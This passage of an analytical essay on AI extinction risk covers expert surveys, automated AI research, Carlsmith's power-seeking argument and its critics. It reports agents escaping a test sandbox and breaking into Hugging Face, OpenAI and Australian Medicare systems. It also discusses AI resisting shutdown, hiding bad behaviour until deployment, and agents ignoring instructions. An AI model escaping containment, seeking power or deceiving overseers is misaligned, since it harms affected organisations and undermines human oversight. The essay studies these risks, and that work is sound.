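Other well-known statements are even harder to compare. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which does not necessarily mean extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and thinks most people could then die. Someone could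 agree with this conditional prediction and still think the overall risk is low, if they expected alignment to improve in time.

Public statements like these aren't a representative sample of expert opinion, because a researcher who thinks the risk is alarmingly high has a strong reason to say so, while one who thinks it is one in a million may never mention it. The statements do show that some people with detailed knowledge of the newest systems are seriously worried, and that senior staff will say so about their own employer's products.

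### Who takes part

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticism of the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about AI's existential risks.

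Dietterich's point about the assumption has little effect on the headline figure. Only the question about long-run outcomes required the assumption, and the more direct questions about extinction produced medians at least as high. Van Erven's point is stronger, because the median doubled when Grace and colleagues named a broad cause, so the answers depend on what respondents happen to imagine.

The critics also questioned the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer, and noted that the survey left out conferences devoted to AI ethics. Among those who did answer, seniority made little difference to the extinction estimates. Omitting the ethics conferences leaves a real gap in a survey of everyone who studies AI, but a smaller one in a survey of the people who build it.

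Grace responded to the objection that worried people were more likely to take part. AI Impacts offered payment of about $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Most convincingly, researchers who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which people with a strong interest in AI risk can't have produced.

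This leaves sceptics who, like Dietterich, refused to take part. In an informal poll of people who had declined a later survey, two of 12 mentioned reasons connected with their views. Grace says this could mean that such people are around 10% of those who don't respond, but thinks that unlikely. If they were 10%, they would make up about 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them had given extinction a probability of zero, adding them would move the median to the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. A much larger boycott could change the median.

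Low participation is a bigger problem in the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from about 4% of the people they invited. The 7.6% response rate they report includes everyone who started the survey. They offered no payment and acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

### Whether experts are good at this

Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, because it has never happened and could happen only once. Researchers' forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check, and some have been badly wrong. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. Less than three years later, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

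More recent forecasts also underestimated AI in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for 15 years. AI achieved this within about a year, and then also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Two such proofs in three months are strong evidence that the experts expected too little, although a single surprise would not have proved their probability wrong.

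Researchers have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016, and by 2023 the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later. Where researchers have underestimated AI's abilities, that is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but not necessarily to raise the odds of extinction, which also depend on whether people can control the systems and how they use them.

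People may also struggle to express very small risks as percentages. In one experiment, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their odds of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Grace answers that AI researchers are used to numbers, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reason to think few researchers meant one in a million, but not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk.

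### What the numbers are good for

The surveys show that some people who understand AI take extinction seriously, which the public could reasonably have doubted before. This would hold even if the true median estimate of the risk were 1%. But experts do not agree that AGI is the main thing to fear. Most researchers do not name it as their greatest worry, and they disagree about when it will arrive.

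Surveys of experts are less useful for setting a probability. A government that put 5% into a cost-benefit calculation would be relying on a number that doubles when the question is reworded and varies widely depending on which experts are asked. It would do better to check whether its policy makes sense at both 0.4% and 25%. If a precaution is justified across that range, the government needn't decide which group of experts is right.

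Repeated surveys can also show how opinion changes, provided that the questions and the people surveyed stay similar. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Many researchers have probably become more cautious after the events of 2026, but the difference between the two results can't show how many, because the 2023 survey offered a choice of five speeds, none of which was a complete stop.

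## AI that speeds up AI research

A system that was good at AI research and nothing else would fail every definition of AGI described above. But its owners could use it to design a successor with broader abilities, and after a few generations they might have an AGI or a superintelligence. Using AI systems to develop better ones is called automated AI research, and many researchers therefore now watch for it more closely than for AGI itself.

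This threshold is also easier to observe, because a company can measure how much research its models do and how quickly they improve without defining intelligence. The main worry is speed. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months. People would then have much less time to notice a dangerous new ability and learn to control it.

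### The feedback loop

In his argument about an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good explained why a machine might design a better one, but not how long each improvement would take. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the process into three stages. Better models provide more research labour. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. More effort then produces better models, which restarts the loop.

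The important question is whether this loop would speed up over time if computing power stayed the same and all the gains had to come from software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Better models make research faster, but the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more work.

Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is greater than 1, progress accelerates. If *r* is less than 1, progress slows down, even though AI is doing the research. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and a doubling of software quality doubles the speed of research. Then

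next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

Suppose *r* is 1.5. Each doubling of software quality takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before, but the improved AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.79 times as long. If *r* is 0.75, each doubling takes 2.52 times as much work and therefore 1.26 times as long. Starting from a doubling time of six months, the two cases develop as follows:

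| Doubling of software quality | Time if *r* = 1.5 | Time if *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Fourth | 3.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 15.1 months |
| All five | 20 months | 50 months |

Software becomes 32 times as good in both cases. But if *r* stayed at 1.5, quality would become infinite within 29 months. That can't happen, because there must be a limit to how good software can get on a given set of chips. Davidson and Houlden's model of the loop therefore includes the distance to that limit, as well as the diminishing returns from adding more researchers in parallel.

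Nobody knows the value of *r*. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, based on past improvements in algorithms. But those improvements relied on human labour and a growing supply of computing power, so they are an uncertain guide to what AI could achieve with a fixed supply.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

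The best evidence about the loop comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

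METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

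METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had played a part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, which makes it much harder to assess than the acceleration itself.

METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the report. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR could still say it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check its reasons.

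The redactions make the report weaker public evidence, but they aren't a good reason to dismiss it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its conclusions were not all convenient for the company. Evidence of rapid progress might please investors, but it could also trigger commitments in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed those models posed little catastrophic risk.

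The result also surprised well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and thinks outsiders had paid too little attention to what people inside the companies were saying.

Even if METR is right, its report does not show that *r* is greater than 1, because progress should speed up while AI takes over a growing share of research, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is less than 1, that speed-up will fade once AI does nearly all the work, unless computing power grows fast enough to make up for it. Davidson therefore treats the report as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, which he thinks "could still go either way".

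### Computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of computing power. If extra labour achieves little without extra computing power, the feedback loop may stall even when AI can do all of a researcher's work.

The METR report counts against the most extreme version of this argument. Davidson first wrote that it ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, because progress had doubled without faster growth in computing power. Six days later he had softened this, writing that the result only counted against the view that extra labour barely helps, and did not test the more plausible view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. He also noted that some useful algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might never find them.

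Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Suppose growth in training compute and software improvements each used to provide half of the progress. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has increased, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this increase in labour was about four to nine times. She then raised the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

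A tenfold increase would be like giving every researcher ten days of working time each day. Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12. That agreement is only weak support. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more of it to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli concludes that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration, instead of METR's 80%.

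He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

In this example, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, but he has not shown that the company did it. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether it did, because a company can give experiments more computing power without using more to train its main models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing power, which would help answer the question.

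Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour at fixed computing power less than doubles research effort. In the example where *r* is 1.5, each doubling of software quality would take about 8% longer than the one before, instead of 21% less time. The loop would accelerate only if *r* exceeded about 1.8. The same software could therefore produce an intelligence explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on how much researchers rely on experiments.

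Better algorithms can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, however, so the same chips may be able to run more experiments. Eth and Davidson think workarounds like this could keep the loop going. They also considered that training a new model from scratch takes months. In the faster case in the table, the fifth doubling takes only 2.4 months, so developers would need quicker training runs or ways to improve models they had already trained.

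### Tasks other than coding

AI research also involves choosing questions, interpreting results, coordinating with colleagues and waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 20 times as fast, the level that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder. If nothing else gets faster, the researcher becomes only

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/20) = 1.9

times as productive. Even instant coding would only double the output. Thomas Kwa makes this point about code itself: if other tasks are a strict bottleneck, no improvement in coding speed can raise the total amount of code beyond a fixed limit.

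In practice, the limit may be less strict. When code takes little effort to write, researchers can reorganise their work to use more of it, for example by testing five versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which is best. This uses more computing power, so removing the bottleneck in coding can worsen the one in computing power.

If METR is right about both the size and the cause of the acceleration, AI must already be helping with much more than coding. Under Cotra's assumptions, making researchers 1.9 times as productive would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the doubling METR estimates. People who think AI is still only a coding tool therefore have to question that estimate or find another cause, such as the extra compute for experiments that Tadepalli suggests.

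### Research judgment

The clearest evidence for a remaining bottleneck comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. To test AI agents on research that can't be scored automatically, they gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. They call this method a shadow evaluation.

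One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when data in tables has changed from the data a model was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate computing credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the collaborators who had made predictions. The agents' first ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas, but those authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

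Kirgis and colleagues identified five failings:

- **Poor judgment about what was publishable.** The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data, then presented weak negative results as important findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When AI reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents mostly added caveats or made narrower claims instead of designing a better one.
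- **Ineffective backtracking.** Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, even though neither paper had met its own agent's standard.
- **Drift from instructions.** The agents ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

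Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-table project using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with different software around the model. That agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways. It also managed its resources badly, but it made the opposite mistake from the first agent, spending its entire model budget in just over two days.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected their choices. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in this kind of research. By December there were also newer models than those they had used. Still, the reviews were so negative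 that a little bias is unlikely to explain them.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". A person who checked the data-table agent on the second day could have told it to abandon its approach and start again. With such supervision, an agent with excellent engineering skills but poor judgment could greatly speed up research.

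The need for supervision limits the loop, because a company can run many more copies of a model but can't quickly hire more experienced researchers. The pace of progress could increase several times over and then level off once those researchers had no time left to supervise more work. Whether this happens depends partly on how much of AI development needs open-ended judgment. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much does, and they accept that companies might make rapid progress by improving scores on well-specified tasks.

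Developers may also be able to train models to have better judgment. The AI reviewers in the experiment noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, and the agents' own review system never recommended accepting either paper. If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use its verdicts to train models. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

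### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them said automating AI research was one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many expected models to progress from coding assistants to collaborators and then to autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

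The 20 out of 25 can't be taken as an estimate of opinion across the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on closely related subjects, recommendations or professional contacts. People who already thought the subject important were probably more likely to take part. The result does show that some people who work on automated research are concerned about it, including some who doubt that it will cause an explosion.

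The split between academics and company staff has several possible explanations. Company researchers can see unreleased models and know how much their own work has changed, but their jobs may attract people who already expect rapid progress. Academics have less to gain from expecting it, but they may judge the technology by older or weaker systems. METR's report gives some support to the company researchers' view of how much AI already helps. It does much less to settle whether growth will be explosive, which depends on *r* and on bottlenecks that may appear only later.

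Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research models for internal use. Some pointed out that a company might gain more by using scarce computing power for its own research than by selling access to it. The public would then see only part of any acceleration. Mowshowitz says this has already happened at Anthropic. Someone looking only at its public models could conclude that progress jumped once without a lasting change in pace, but that explanation is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included.

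## Why generality is thought to be dangerous in itself

Faster progress makes loss of control more likely only if very capable systems have some tendency to escape control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most carefully laid-out argument that they do. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises and assigns each a probability, so readers who disagree can find the premise they reject and see how much it affects the conclusion.

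### Power as a means to an end

Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve much once someone has switched it off. An AI that makes plans might therefore try to gain power or prevent its own shutdown, without valuing either for its own sake. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a planning system with the wrong goals could work against the people trying to stop it.

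Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should hesitate to build something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people can decide how to train an AI.

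He therefore relies on three more specific properties. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. And that model is accurate enough to represent what the system could gain from having power over people. None of this requires AGI, since a system could be useless at most jobs and still have all three properties.

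### The six premises

Carlsmith's premises cover the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. The last column is an interpretation, because Carlsmith does not sort the premises this way.

| Premise | Probability | Running total | What does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build systems with the three properties at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Agency, plus great ability in a few fields |
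| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | Agency |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but look good enough to use | 40% | 20.8% | Agency and generality |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Access to resources |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Speed and access to resources |
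| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None of these; it is a judgment about value |

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Developers will want systems that plan if planning makes the systems more useful. Carlsmith mainly doubts this because collections of highly specialised systems might do the same work without together forming an agent. Generality matters less here, although a system needs to know a good deal about people and institutions to understand power. A chess program, for example, plans very well but has no concept of the people who programmed it.

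Generality matters most for the claim that safe systems are much harder to build. Developers train a system until it does well on some measurable test, but they don't directly control what it aims at, so it may pass for the wrong reasons. They can test a narrow system in most of the situations it will face, but a general one will face many that nobody thought of. A capable system might even behave well on purpose until its release. It would first have to know whether it was in training or in use, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate precondition. Carlsmith gave the claim that safe systems are much harder to build a probability of only 40%. He thought that such deception was a fairly specific behaviour, that ordinary tests should catch many other problems, and that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

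A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A system needs access to money, networks or equipment to do that much damage, and someone has to provide these or fail to protect them. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and thought people might learn from them. But he expected the least cautious developers to go ahead anyway, putting pressure on the others to follow.

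Whether such damage permanently disempowers humanity depends largely on how fast it happens, since slow failures leave time for correction. Carlsmith doesn't assume a sudden leap in AI ability, but he thinks failures could keep getting worse even after people noticed them, if nobody had found a safe design that could compete with the unsafe ones.

Generality thus plays a smaller part in the argument than public debate about AGI suggests. Its main effect is to combine abilities that are less dangerous apart. For example, hacking skill is normally a tool for whoever has it, but a system that can also plan over weeks, understand its overseers and pay for its own computing power could use that skill to help prevent people from stopping it. A general system is also useful in more places, so people are likely to give it access to more of them.

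### What moves the total

| Changed premise | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Developers will certainly be able to build such systems (65% becomes 100%) | 7.9% |
| Safe systems are probably not much harder to build (40% becomes 10%) | 1.3% |
| Safe systems are probably much harder to build (40% becomes 80%) | 10.3% |
| Trillion-dollar failures rarely grow into disempowerment (40% becomes 5%) | 0.6% |

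Raising any one premise to 100% brings the total to at most 12.8%, because the other premises remain uncertain. Smaller increases to several premises can have nearly as much effect. For example, raising the first five to 85%, 85%, 50%, 70% and 50% gives 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs produced totals of about 1% and 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The probabilities of the premises also depend on timing, which multiplying them doesn't show. In 2021 Carlsmith thought researchers might have nearly 50 years to learn how to build safe systems. If powerful planning systems arrive by 2030, the probability of the first premise rises to 100%, but the probability that safe ones are much harder to build should rise too. If the latter rises to 60%, the overall probability is 12%.

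Splitting an argument into more premises can also make the overall estimate too low, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also worried that his estimate might be too high, because specific stories about the distant future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed this one with already shared his concern.

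### Intelligence without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that great ability leads so easily to great power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it as something like a separate species. By "normal" they don't mean minor, and Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*

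Their central distinction is between intelligence and power, which was also the theme of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Power depends on money, tools, legal authority and other people's cooperation as well as on ability. A brilliant adviser whom nobody listens to has little power. People can likewise decide how much power to give an AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hand power to AI slowly. Before a new ability changes the economy, companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. An organisation is unlikely to trust an AI with its most important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones, so dangerous tendencies should show up while the stakes are low. People can also control a system without being sure that its goals are right, much as a bank limits what a dishonest employee could steal.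 They can monitor it, audit it, install automatic shut-offs and give it only the access its task requires.

The point about slow adoption is weaker against loss of control than it appears. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were discussing people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI agent that gains access without permission. A system that could tell when the stakes were low might also behave well until they were high. The point about ordinary controls still holds despite both objections, provided that people use those controls.

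Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more weight to the possibility of rapid change. In July 2026 Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published that November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to be widely available. They treat alignment as only one of several defences and want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. They also criticise some of the AI industry's harshest opponents for sharing the industry's belief that superintelligence would be all-powerful.

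Self-improving AI is a large exception. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, the scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled makes the exception harder to dismiss. The two camps now disagree more about how long AI will remain a normal technology than about whether it is one today. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which may be so but is no reason to think the essay is wrong.

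### Growth and goals

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI could improve fast enough to escape human control. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that growth tends to slow because good ideas get harder to find. For example, it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as it did in the early 1970s. He also points to bottlenecks and to limits on energy and materials. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

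These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion that never stops. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because it relies less on rapid self-improvement than many others do. An AI needn't be thousands of times more intelligent than people to be hard to control, so a burst of growth in intelligence that stalled after a year could be enough.

Critics have also challenged one reason for expecting AI systems to have bad goals. Some writers argue that many possible goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but only a few of them are what its developers intended, so it will probably end up with one of the others. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to recognise pictures. Far more rules fit the training pictures and fail on new ones than work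 for both, yet trained networks usually get new pictures right. Training favours some rules over others, so we can't predict which one a network will learn just by counting them.

Belrose and Pope are right that the counting argument is bad, but refuting it doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Carlsmith makes a more modest claim, that developers select systems by their behaviour without directly controlling their goals. Whether that leads to trouble depends on which goals and habits training favours.

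### Bengio's replies

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, expects trouble because developers can't list everything that an AI must not do. They give it a goal and approximate limits instead. If it can't easily reach the goal within those limits, a system that is good at finding solutions will tend to find loopholes, as a company's lawyers do when they follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose.

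Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, answered a series of common objections in 2024:

- **AI only predicts the next word, or lacks true intelligence.** What matters is what a system can do and what it aims at, however it works inside.
- **AGI is decades away.** Nobody can be sure of that, and laws and treaties can take decades too.
- **AI will never match every human ability.** It would only need to match the best AI researchers, because one trained model could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up the rest.
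- **A superintelligent AI would cooperate with us.** Bargains are reliable only when neither side is confident of defeating the other.
- **Good AIs would outnumber bad ones.** An attacker may have the advantage. People hesitate to release a pathogen that might kill them too, but an AI intent on eliminating humanity would have no such worry.
- **This is Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake outweighs a tiny probability.** The probability isn't tiny, since the median AI researcher in a large survey put it at 5%.

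The 5% figure is too unstable to rely on heavily. But the reply succeeds without it, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above the probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspect.

Bengio's explanation of where a dangerous goal might come from supports Carlsmith's argument less. Bengio's simplest answer is that someone who would welcome AI overlords could supply the goal. That is a reason to fear autonomous systems, but it would be misuse as much as misalignment, and it doesn't show that training goes wrong by itself.

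He thinks that, in general, people need very strong evidence before dismissing a danger when the stakes are this high. This is reasonable advice for a company that can delay a release, but it is less helpful to a government deciding which of several dangers to prioritize when each has a terrible worst case.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil to discuss AI systems that would far exceed humans in both number and ability. One of their main disagreements was over how strongly the good behaviour of most current models suggests that such systems would be safe. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought the world needed a better plan in either case.

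### The agent incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed how agents behave when a task is hard and a limit stands in the way. The best known is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack computer systems, and had disabled certain safeguards to see their full abilities. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents escaped it and broke into both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this was an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. An unreleased research model carried out much of the attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

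Many copies took part in the attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) cites independent investigators' estimate that about 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. It also reports that METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 700 joined in the attack. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

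In June an OpenAI agent also broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. The government disclosed the breach only in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026) highlights OpenAI's statement on 25 September that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models. Governments and universities ran some of the websites involved, though OpenAI rated most of the cases less severe.

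OpenAI also found earlier incidents on its own systems. In May, agents unexpectedly began using an internal system to communicate with one another, and in early July agents compromised that system and caused an outage.

People who worry about loss of control see the Hugging Face attack as a small version of what they had predicted. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers considered it the first real-world example of this, and that many called it a "warning shot". The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The break-in was serious, yet it did not require AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it, and the same model showed poor judgment when Kirgis and colleagues asked it to do open-ended research, using up its whole budget in about two days.

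Sceptics blame failures of ordinary security. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, researchers describe the attack, which reached four accounts, as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, recounts that the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to a popular account that portrayed the agents as a series of secret "AI civilizations". Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, but concluded that companies must test and isolate their models far better. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the event a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for one in which small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw because the system is so complex and its parts so closely linked.

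The sceptics are probably right that better controls would have prevented the attack. OpenAI itself says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also had warnings, having seen models escape their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Months before the attack, two employees had told executives that nobody was monitoring the tests properly. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

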